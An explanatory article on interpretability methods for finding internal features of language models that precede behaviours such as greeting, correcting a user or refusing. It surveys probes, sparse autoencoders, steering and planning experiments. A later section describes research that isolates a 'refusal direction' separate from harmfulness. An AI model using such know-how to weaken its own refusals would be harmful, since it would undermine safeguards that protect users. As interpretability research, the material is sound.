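# Identifying internal features that precede conversational behaviours in language models

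## What it means for a feature to precede a behaviour

A chat model is an AI system that answers a user in written conversation, producing one small piece of text at a time. Before the first piece appears, the model has already turned the user's message into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what such models compute internally, search the activations for features, which are patterns that stand for something a person can describe, such as a city, a tone of voice or a programming error. Some features carry information, before any text appears, about whether the reply will greet the user, correct a mistake, refuse, praise, criticise or slip into a role. These features could give early warning of a behaviour, and if a feature also helps to produce the behaviour, adjusting the feature could change it. Most of the detailed public evidence comes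 from open models with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which anyone can download and examine. Anthropic and OpenAI have also reported on their own models, but outsiders cannot examine the internals of those models to repeat the work.

### From a conversation to a list of numbers

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special markers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The model is a transformer, a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a description of this stack that later interpretability work builds on. At each token position, the model starts with a vector, or list of numbers, that represents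 the token. Each layer takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one position to another, while the layers between them process each position separately. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into the scores for the next token.

An activation is the vector at one token position in one layer. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information from an early layer stays available until a later layer removes it, and attention can copy it to later tokens. The activation at the end of a user's message can therefore hold a lot of information about the preceding text.

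A transformer only continues a sequence, so nothing in it distinguishes a user from an assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, describes how developers produce a conversation by using a chat template to wrap each message in markers. Suppose a user types "Bats are blind, so how do they find fruit?" The model receives a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The final token of this prompt is the last prompt position. The model uses the activation there to compute the first word of its reply, such as "Fruit" in "Fruit bats find food by sight and smell; they are not blind."

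Without that closing marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Formats differ, even between chat models trained from the same base model. In some, nothing follows the end of the user's turn, so the last prompt position falls on an earlier marker. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a template that ends in "Assistant:", so the last prompt position is the colon.

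### Directions, features and the tools for finding them

To find a feature such as "greeting", researchers look at directions, because there is no good reason to expect a single entry in the activation to represent it. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and the matrices that interact with it, without changing what the model does, so individual entries have no special standing. A direction is a vector $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1 in the same space as the activation $\mathbf{h}$. Projecting the activation onto it gives one number, $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{d}$, the sum of the products of matching entries. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8).

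A feature is a direction that appears to stand for something a person can describe. The existence of such directions is a hypothesis with a fair amount of support. A related hypothesis, superposition, is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) acknowledges that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

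If a researcher already has labelled examples, the obvious tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations. The simplest kind learns a direction and a cut-off, and classifies an example as positive when the activations' projection onto that direction exceeds the cut-off.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. The first half, the encoder, takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and computes how active each feature $i$ is:

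$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum over all $F$ features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

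The vector $\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$, scaled to length 1, is the feature's direction. Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\rVert_2\right]$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily activity is penalised relative to poor reconstruction. The factor $\lVert\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\rVert_2$ stops the network from reducing the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions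 accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A behaviour whose trace lies in the remaining variance, which may be as much as 35%, will have no feature in the dictionary.

Researchers use the logit lens to see which words a direction promotes. They pass the direction through the unembedding, skipping all later layers, and list the tokens whose scores rise most. For the "desperate" direction that Sofroniew and colleagues extracted, the list includes "urgent" and "bankrupt". The method measures only a direction's direct effect on the next token. A feature that shapes a reply through later layers or later positions may produce a list of tokens with no apparent pattern.

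Steering means changing activations along a direction during generation to change the reply. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, took the activations for the prompt "Love", subtracted those for "Hate", and added the scaled difference while a model continued the phrase "I hate you because". The model produced an insult without steering and a declaration of love with it.

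### Behaviour as a property of the whole reply

"Greets the user" describes a whole reply rather than any single token in it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ the complete reply. A behaviour is a rule $g$ that assigns a value to $y$, such as the number of tokens, or 1 if the reply corrects a false claim and 0 if it does not. A person, a program or another model applies the rule once the reply is complete. The probe has to predict $g(y)$ from the prompt's activations alone.

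Dong and colleagues also require that the first token of the reply not determine the value of $g$, because the model computes that token from the activation at the last prompt position. If "Hello" determines $g$, a probe can succeed by detecting that the model is about to output "Hello", which is ordinary next-token prediction. Correcting a false claim easily meets this condition, since a reply about bats that opens with "Fruit" may or may not go on to correct the claim. Greeting is harder because most greetings come right at the start, so a researcher has to vary the wording enough that no single opening token determines $g$.

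A feature precedes a behaviour if its value before the behaviour starts predicts $g(y)$. This value is often measured at the last prompt position, but it can also be measured during the reply, for example at the end of the second sentence when a correction arrives in the third. Here, "predicts" means that, on prompts that weren't used to find the feature, the behaviour occurs more often when the feature's value is high than when it is low. If the software picks each token partly at random, the same prompt may lead to one reply that corrects the user and another that doesn't, so a feature can at best predict how likely a correction is. Dong and colleagues took the most likely token at every step, so each prompt had a single reply.

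To precede a behaviour, a feature must be active at the right place and must also distinguish replies that show the behaviour from other replies. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports an SAE feature that is more active than any other on the token that opens each assistant message, and links it to ChatGPT's default tone. If a feature took the same high value before every reply, it would precede none of these behaviours, because its value could not indicate, for example, which replies will contain a greeting.

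### "Hello" and greeting, "Actually" and correcting

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, has an entry for a feature in an early layer of GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model. Its Neuronpedia page puts "greet" and "greeting" at the top of the tokens it promotes. This is a token-level feature, one that concerns the current token or the very next one. An anticipatory feature is active before a behaviour begins and predicts that the behaviour will follow over many tokens. An idealised pair shows how far the two can come apart at the last prompt position:

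| The reply begins | Feature that promotes "Hello" | Feature that precedes a greeting |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello! What can I do for you?" | high | high |
| "Good morning, nice to hear from you." | low | high |
| "Bonjour, ravi de vous lire." | low | high |
| "Hello World is the usual first program." | high | low |

A feature that promotes the word "Actually" will have high activation before "Actually, bats can see", which corrects the user, and equally high activation before "Actually, that's a lovely idea", which doesn't. Its activation will be low before a reply that starts with "Fruit bats find food by sight and smell", although that reply also corrects the user. A feature for correcting should have high activation before both replies about bats, and before a French translation of either, but low activation before the compliment.

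Some features represent the same concept in several languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features represented the request for an opposite in all three, and separate features represented which language to write in. When the researchers replaced the shared features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. Across longer texts, features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to a language, and those in the middle were much less so. The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to look for a greeting feature that is not tied to the word "Hello".

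Feature names can be misleading. One feature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is labelled "Welcoming messages" on Neuronpedia, with an explanation that links it to polite offers of help. Another feature from the same collection is labelled ["Sure"](#) and responds to the acknowledgement that opens many replies.

Language models write the site's Neuronpedia labels by looking at text on which a feature is active, so each label is a guess that still needs to be tested. The explanation of the welcoming feature also describes when the feature is active during an offer of help, which is not evidence that it is active beforehand.

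A feature can have a strong statistical link to a behaviour because it tracks wording or topic. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the features active on refusals with those active on wrong answers. A feature for stiff official vocabulary ("hereby", "pursuant") was active on 97% of refusals and 40% of wrong answers. The feature that best distinguished the two was active on 82% of refusals and 12% of wrong answers, and the prompts that activated it most strongly were questions about prizes awarded after the model's training data ends. Both features separate refusals from wrong answers, but that is not enough to call either one a refusal feature.

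### Predicting, being used and controlling

People often conflate three claims about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence: that it predicts the behaviour, that the model uses it to produce the behaviour, and that changing it changes the behaviour.

A feature only has to correlate with a behaviour to predict it. A user who opens with "Good morning!" will probably get a greeting back, so a feature that detects the user's greeting will also predict the model's greeting. To find out whether activations add any information beyond the text, researchers compare them with a text-only baseline, a classifier given only the words of the prompt. Dong and colleagues call successful prediction "response planning", but a probe alone cannot justify so strong a phrase. They also cite earlier findings that models encode more information than they actively use.

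A model uses a feature when the feature, at the value it takes without intervention, is part of the computation that produces the reply. The natural test is to suppress the feature and see whether the behaviour goes away. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes a model that answered "Green" when asked for the colour of grass. Two of the active features looked nearly identical, with similar example texts and logit-lens lists full of "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature fed later features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use, and when the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. So whether a model uses a feature depends on the prompt.

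The researchers then assembled ten groups of look-alike features and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the members of each by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 from example texts alone and 0.446 with the logit lens added. With information about which later features each one feeds, it scored 0.355. The usual descriptions of a feature are evidently poor evidence of whether it affects the answer. A model may also have a second route to the same reply, so a feature may contribute to the reply even if suppressing it changes nothing.

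Control is about what happens when someone sets a feature to a value it would not otherwise have. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), strengthening certain SAE features made role-play characters comfort the user or ask repeatedly whether they could help, though the characters kept their identities. This shows that the features can cause these behaviours, but not that they rise before an ordinary offer of help. The size of the change also matters, because a large one may work through a mechanism the model never uses by itself. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, had to set synonym features to six times their normal activity to make the model give synonyms instead of opposites.

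The same researchers also give an example in which all three claims hold up reasonably well. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. Suppressing them changed the ending and the words that led up to it. When the researchers injected a planned word into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. However, they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. A rhyme word is also an easier target than a behaviour such as correcting the user, because a program can check for it by matching a string.

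## How much of a reply can be predicted before its first word

Developers train a language model to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. This objective does not explicitly include the end of a line or the length of a reply, so why the activation at the last prompt position would carry information about either needs an explanation. Training may reward a model for computing early what later positions will need. Alternatively, the information that a model needs for its next token may also be useful for later ones. A probe could predict the reply in both cases, but only the first counts as planning.

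### Why next-token training leaves traces of later tokens

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, gave two explanations for why a model's hidden states can contain information about later tokens, which they called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, training leads the model to compute something at one position because it will be useful at later ones. Suppose a user asks, "If bats are blind, how do they find fruit?" When the model processes "blind", it may work out that bats can see. This doesn't help it predict the comma that follows, but attention can retrieve the result once the reply begins. With breadcrumbs, information the model computes to predict the next token is also useful for later ones. If the user writes in French, the model needs that fact for the first word of its reply and again for the fiftieth, so a probe at the last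 prompt position can predict a French reply even though the model has prepared nothing specifically for later words.

To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained myopically, meaning that training did not adjust the computation at earlier positions to reduce errors at later ones. The results suggested breadcrumbs in models the size of GPT-2, but pre-caching became more important in larger models.

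Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced the training signal itself. Training adds up the prediction errors at all positions into a loss $L$ and uses its gradient, $\nabla L$, to adjust the parameters. For the activation at any one position and layer, the gradient splits exactly into three parts:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

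The direct part passes through that activation to the prediction of the next token. The pre-cached part passes through it to predictions at later positions, through attention. The shared part doesn't pass through the activation but still affects it, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. If a feature helps at the fiftieth token, training strengthens the parameters that compute it, and they then also compute it at the tenth token, where it may not help.

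A toy task shows how much pre-caching can improve accuracy. A model is given ten random tokens and must then output the token that most often followed "A" among them. To do this, it must record at each random token whether the previous one was "A", although this doesn't help it predict the next random token. Ordinary models got the first answer right 99% of the time, and myopic models 76%.

The researchers also trained a model on moves from the board game Othello. Probes could recover the pieces even on squares that do not affect which moves are legal next, though less accurately than on squares that do. For the irrelevant squares, the direct signal's contribution was indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared signals both contributed.

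On simple children's stories, four-layer myopic models finished with a loss of 3.29, against 2.53 for ordinary ones. That is like choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens instead of 13. Probes could read parts of speech and other syntax about equally well from both, so syntax does not account for the gap. But in the middle layers, a feature for how far through the story a token lies depended more on the pre-cached signal than on the direct one. Of the features in the experiment, this one most resembles a property of a whole reply. The models were tiny and trained for only 1,000 steps, so the gap may be a different size in larger ones.

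Repeating the training of a large model to trace its gradients would cost too much. For Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues used a measure that needs only the finished model. They removed one SAE feature at a token position $i$ where it was highly active, and measured $d_j$, the change in the model's predicted probabilities for the token at position $j$. The ratio of later to immediate effects is

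$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

If removing a feature changes the prediction of the next token by 0.1 and the predictions of the four tokens after that by 0.05 each, the feature's $Q$ is 2. Among the 14,565 features analysed, one for the article "An" had a $Q$ of 0.011, and one for class and method definitions in computer code had a $Q$ of about 13,700.

If models pre-cache information for later tokens, the features that help predict those tokens should have a high $Q$. Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map from the activation at one token to the tokens up to five places ahead, then checked which features' directions the map relied on. It relied less on features with a high $Q$ than on features that mainly affect the next token, which they consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But they only tested predictions of particular tokens a few places ahead. A feature that makes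 a reply critical could influence every sentence without determining the word five places ahead, so a map trained to predict that word would rely little on it.

The distance also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), information about later tokens declined steadily in models trained on a synthetic grammar. It stayed comparatively high on a long path-finding task, where it helps to work back from the destination.

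### Six attributes of a whole reply

Early experiments tried to predict individual words. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) copied a single activation from GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, into an unrelated prompt optimised to draw out the model's upcoming words. They recovered later tokens with about 48% accuracy, compared with 20% when predicting only from counts of which token usually follows which.

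Dong and colleagues moved on to attributes of the whole reply. They chose six, in three groups, and applied a labelling rule $g$ to each finished reply $y$:

| Group | What the prompt asks for | Value of $g(y)$ | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | An answer to an everyday request | Number of tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Structure | A maths solution in numbered steps | Number of steps, up to 8 | GSM8K, MATH |
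| Content | A story continuation with a new animal | Which of four animals | TinyStories, ROCStories |
| Content | An explanation, then a choice of option | Which of five options | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
| Behaviour | An analysis of a hard question, then a choice | Whether the choice is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Behaviour | A discussion of a claim, then a verdict | Whether the verdict fits the facts | CREAK, FEVER |

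Both behaviour tasks measure whether the model is right, which is narrower than what "behaviour" usually means. The task in the last row comes closest to correcting a user. Its prompt contains a claim, such as that Warner Bros. made *The Wizard of Oz*, and the model has to discuss it before agreeing or saying it is unsure. To keep the opening from revealing the label, the researchers discarded replies that named the animal in the first two words, and multiple-choice replies that put the answer at the start of a sentence. They also balanced the classes so that a probe could not score well by always guessing the most common class.

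The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, each in a base version and in an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests. The base models saw a few worked examples in the prompt first. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. From an activation $\mathbf{h}$ they compute

$$\hat{g} = \mathbf{V}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{c}$$

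Each row of $\mathbf{W}$ acts as a direction, so a probe with a hidden width of 8 combines eight projections of the activation. Accuracy levelled off at a width of about 8 for the behaviour attributes, 16 for structure and 32 for content. Even the behaviour attributes may therefore take more than one direction to read.

The probes beat chance on all six tasks. With balanced classes, chance is 25% for the animals, 20% for the options and 50% for each behaviour task. Predicted length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values in the instruction-tuned models and more weakly in the base models. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent content and behaviour during its original training, but also needs the later tuning to represent structure.

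These scores are based partly on activations from well into a reply, where the preceding text gives a probe much more information than it has before the first word. The researchers enlarged the dataset by cutting replies off several tokens before the key information appeared, such as the animal's name or the end of the reply, and adding the activations from those points. The paper also reports the test score for the best combination of layer and hidden width. With 11 widths and around 30 layers, there are hundreds of combinations, so the best score may be partly due to luck if the test examples were also used to choose it.

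The probes kept some of their accuracy on unfamiliar data. A probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, predicted step counts that correlated with the true ones on MATH, and probes for the other attributes stayed above chance on their second dataset. Accuracy for structure peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the end, while accuracy for content peaked in the late layers and accuracy for behaviour was roughly even after the first few. A separate comparison covered models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within a family such as Llama-2, larger models gave better predictions of structure and content, but size did not predict accuracy across families. This comparison excluded behaviour because the larger models made too few mistakes to train probes on.

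Dong and colleagues also applied the trained probes at points along the reply, to predict the choice of animal and whether a medical answer would be correct. Accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and recovered near the end. They interpret this as a broad plan at the start, word-by-word writing in the middle, and growing clarity as the context accumulates. The drop may instead be due to the training data. If most of the cut-off points lay close to the key word, the probes learned from activations at the start of replies and near that word, with few from in between, so they would do worst in the middle whatever the model was doing there.

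Finally, the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers in tokens. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better, far below the probes. The researchers conclude that models encode more about their replies than they can report. However, the comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on thousands of labelled lengths but gave the instruction-tuned models no examples. They also compared each estimate with the length of a reply from an earlier run without the request for an estimate, and that request may change the reply's length.

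### Reading the prompt instead of a plan

Because Dong and colleagues used no random sampling, the prompt alone determines a given model's reply. A maths problem with five quantities will probably need more steps than one with two, and a story that opens beside a pond will probably include a duck or a frog. A probe that detects the problem's complexity or the story's setting will therefore beat chance without detecting a plan. Success on a second dataset doesn't rule this out, since complicated problems need more steps in both GSM8K and MATH. The even accuracy across layers for behaviour doesn't rule it out either, since a model could represent the question's difficulty early, and a probe that detects difficulty would then produce the same pattern.

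The objection has less force for the multiple-choice task. To predict which of five options the model will pick, a classifier that sees only the words would more or less have to answer the question itself, so the probe probably detects an answer the model has already worked out. But the probe cannot show whether the model then writes its explanation to lead to that answer.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that predicting a model's later tokens with a probe doesn't show that the model planned them. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its tokens far ahead, but counting in twos requires no planning. They criticise Dong and colleagues for treating a successful probe as proof of a plan.

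A comparison with the text helps, but its result needs careful reading. The model computes the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the last prompt position from the prompt $x$ and nothing else. Therefore

$$I(\mathbf{h};\, g(y)) \le I(x;\, g(y))$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The activation cannot contain more about the reply than the prompt does. What a baseline can reveal is whether the model has already done work that an ordinary classifier cannot easily repeat. Several comparisons would narrow down what the probes had found:

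| Comparison | What it would rule out | Did Dong and colleagues run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | The probe has learned nothing | Yes |
| A text-only baseline | The probe reads topic, wording or length | No |
| A probe on another model's activations for the same prompts | The probe reads difficulty, or anything else that any model would register | No |
| Prompts matched for topic and difficulty that lead to different replies | The probe reads a difference between topics or difficulty levels | No |
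| Changing the activation while the prompt stays the same | The model carries the information without using it | No |

For the behaviour tasks, the comparison with another model would be especially informative. If Llama's activations predict Llama's mistakes better than Mistral's activations do, they contain something specific to what Llama knows. Otherwise, the probe has found hard questions. Researchers could also test this by changing the prompt instead of the model, using matched prompts that differ in only one detail.

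Random sampling would make the target harder to predict, because a probe could then only predict how often each animal appears. Dong and colleagues suggest averaging over several replies, such as ten, but they leave this to future work, along with testing whether the information they found influences the reply.

### Changing the rhyme while the prompt stays the same

An intervention avoids much of this difficulty because the prompt stays the same and so cannot explain a change in the reply. Hanna and Ameisen define planning by its effects. An internal representation of a word or concept must cause the model both to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later, which they call forward planning, and to write a context in which it fits, which they call backward planning.

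The "grab it" couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku provides evidence of both. The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and Lindsey and colleagues traced the features that contributed to its last word. Features for the rhyming sound, active at "it", activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The "rabbit" features later promoted the word itself, and also contributed to the word "like" through features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison, so the planned ending had influenced the line's grammar.

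Injecting a word had a similar effect. After the line "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", the researchers injected a feature for "green", and the model wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." The couplet no longer rhymes, but the line makes sense and ends on the injected word. In the carrot poem, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting "green" changed the final word only when the researchers intervened at the line break.

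Anthropic has not published the model's parameters, so others have looked for the same mechanism in open models, with mixed results. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the difference in mean activations between first lines ending in one rhyme and first lines ending in another, and added it at a single token. This changed the rhyme of the second line in every model, though less reliably in those that already rhymed poorly. In one poem about a bird's wing, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

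To check whether the earlier words also led towards the new rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. After steered lines, it chose the new rhyme about as often as it chose the original rhyme after unsteered lines. When they steered answers to questions in the same way, the model's choice of "a" or "an" before the answer shifted to suit the new one.

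Most of these models responded strongly only to steering at the last word of the first line. One possible explanation, simpler than planning, is that the intervention changes the model's record of the sound it has to match, which the model then retrieves as it writes. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads (the units that copy information between positions) accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. They attended to the end of the first line throughout, but mostly affected the output towards the end of the second. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also responded strongly to steering at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had.

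Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, focused on the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The most direct test used Gemma 2 2B and pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. Jacopin copied the whole activation at the line break, in every layer, from one poem into the other, and the model then wrote the fourth line. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. In another test on the same model, injecting a feature for a rhyme word at the line break made the model begin the new line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but did not redirect the rhyme at the end of the line. Jacopin interprets these results as limiting where the Claude finding applies, not as refuting it.

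The results from open models are compatible if small models store the rhyme at the last word of the preceding line and retrieve it when they need it. Maar and colleagues changed the activation at that word, whereas Jacopin's copying did not.

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning over a shorter distance in the Qwen-3 family. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". Features for "accountant" were active at "is", before the model had chosen the article. Removing these features made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong. The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion always chose "a". Even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing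 rhyming couplets. For open models of the size that Dong and colleagues mainly probed, the causal evidence of planning therefore extends only to an article or a rhyme, while the probes predicted the length of an answer and the verdict on a claim.

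## Collecting contrasting replies and computing a direction

To find a direction for a behaviour such as greeting or correcting the user, researchers need replies that show the behaviour, replies that don't, and the activations the model computed just before each one. The calculation is short, and most of the work is choosing the examples, because the direction will reflect anything that differs on average between the two sets, including the topic and tone of the user's message.

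### Testing and labelling the replies

Researchers first need a written test for the behaviour that a person could apply to any finished reply. "Corrects the user" is too vague, because it could cover both a reply that contradicts a claim outright and one that only supplies a fact inconsistent with it. A more usable test is whether the user's message contains a false claim and the reply states that the claim is false. If the user says that fruit bats are blind, "They are not blind" passes this test, but "They find fruit by smell" does not. Researchers should write the test before they look at any replies, so that they can't adjust it to suit a direction they have already found.

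Next, researchers send the model a few hundred prompts and sample perhaps ten replies to each. If seven of the ten correct the claim, the prompt has a correction rate of 70%. All ten replies start from the same activation at the last prompt position, so there is no difference at that position between replies that correct the claim and replies that don't. Researchers therefore compare prompts that have a high correction rate with prompts that have a low one.

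Searching for telltale phrases is the easiest way to label thousands of replies, but it is error-prone. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), keyword matching labelled correct chemistry answers as refusals because they contained "As an AI", and labelled a reply agreeing that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. A second review of the 144 stored excerpts, based on what each reply meant, eliminated one steering method's apparent accuracy advantage over another. That review also needs checking, because it relied on a single AI reviewer with access to the original labels and the condition behind each reply.

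Many projects now use a judge model, a language model that receives the test and a reply and returns a label or a score. People then label a random sample of the replies without seeing the judge's labels. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the judge and the person agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If only 10% of replies contain a correction, a judge that always answers "no" agrees with an accurate person 90% of the time, but $\kappa$ is 0. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found high agreement between their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and human labels. They also checked their results with a judge from a different developer.

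The two classes should be about the same size and have a similar mix of topics. Adding examples to one class doesn't shift its average activation if the mix stays the same, but a larger share of questions about animals, for example, does.

The researchers then run each prompt through the model and store the activations. Dong and colleagues did this before generating the replies, and split their examples 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets. Researchers use the validation set to choose the layer and other settings, so the test set stays untouched until the end. All versions of a prompt should go into the same set. Otherwise a probe can appear to have learned the behaviour when it has only memorised the prompt.

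### Contrasting prompts or contrasting replies

A researcher can collect both classes of reply by adding "Greet the user before answering" to half of the prompts and "Answer without a greeting" to the other half. This produces plenty of examples, even of a behaviour that the model rarely shows unprompted. However, the instruction is part of the prompt, so the activation at the last prompt position may represent the instruction to greet. A direction computed from these activations may miss greetings that the model gives without being instructed to.

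Alternatively, the researcher can give no instructions about greeting and sort the replies by whether the model greeted the user. This removes the instruction to greet, but the prompts still differ between the two groups, so the direction may represent a friendly user instead of the upcoming greeting. To limit this, the researcher can look for similar prompts that led to different replies, such as friendly messages that the model answered without a greeting and curt ones that it answered with one.

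If instructions were used to produce the contrasting replies, the researcher can partly remove their influence by deleting them and running each reply through the model again after a neutral prompt. The activations over the reply then no longer depend directly on the instructions. This does not help at the last prompt position, because without the instructions the two prompts are identical and produce the same activations.

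Research on refusals shows that the choice of what to compare matters. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computed its "refusal direction" by comparing activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so this comparison doesn't separate the harmfulness of the request from the model's upcoming refusal.

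Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the exceptions to separate the two. They worked with three open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the activations on harmful requests that the model refused, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{RH}}$, and on harmless requests that it accepted, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{AH}}$. They then took harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, and computed which average each activation $\mathbf{h}$ resembled more:

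$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{AH}})$$

The cosine of two vectors is the projection of one onto the other after scaling both to length 1, so a positive $s$ means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the user's message, the exceptions mostly grouped by content, with harmful requests resembling other harmful requests even if the model answered them. At the last prompt position, a few template tokens later, the exceptions grouped by reply, although in Llama 2 this appeared only in the later layers. The same contrast can therefore yield a direction for harmful requests or for refusals, depending on where the researcher reads the activations. Without the exceptions, the data could not have been used to tell these two apart.

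### Keeping the last words identical

If greeted messages tend to end in "!" and the others in a full stop, a probe that reads the last token of the message can separate them by punctuation alone. To prevent this, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ early and end in exactly the same words:

- "My textbook says bats are blind. How do they find fruit?"
- "My textbook says bats are nocturnal. How do they find fruit?"

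Only the first message calls for a correction. The tokens are the same from the full stop onwards, so any difference between the activations there must have come from the earlier words through attention. But that difference could reflect only the word "blind". Adding "My textbook says hens are nocturnal. How do they find food?" puts "nocturnal" among the false claims, and adding a true claim about a blind animal puts "blind" among the true ones. In *They Infer What You Meant*, a study of users who want recognition or criticism, Kwon (2026) combined identical endings with eight phrasings of each kind of message.

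The researchers still have to label the replies, because a model may not correct the claim about bats even when the prompt was written to draw out a correction.

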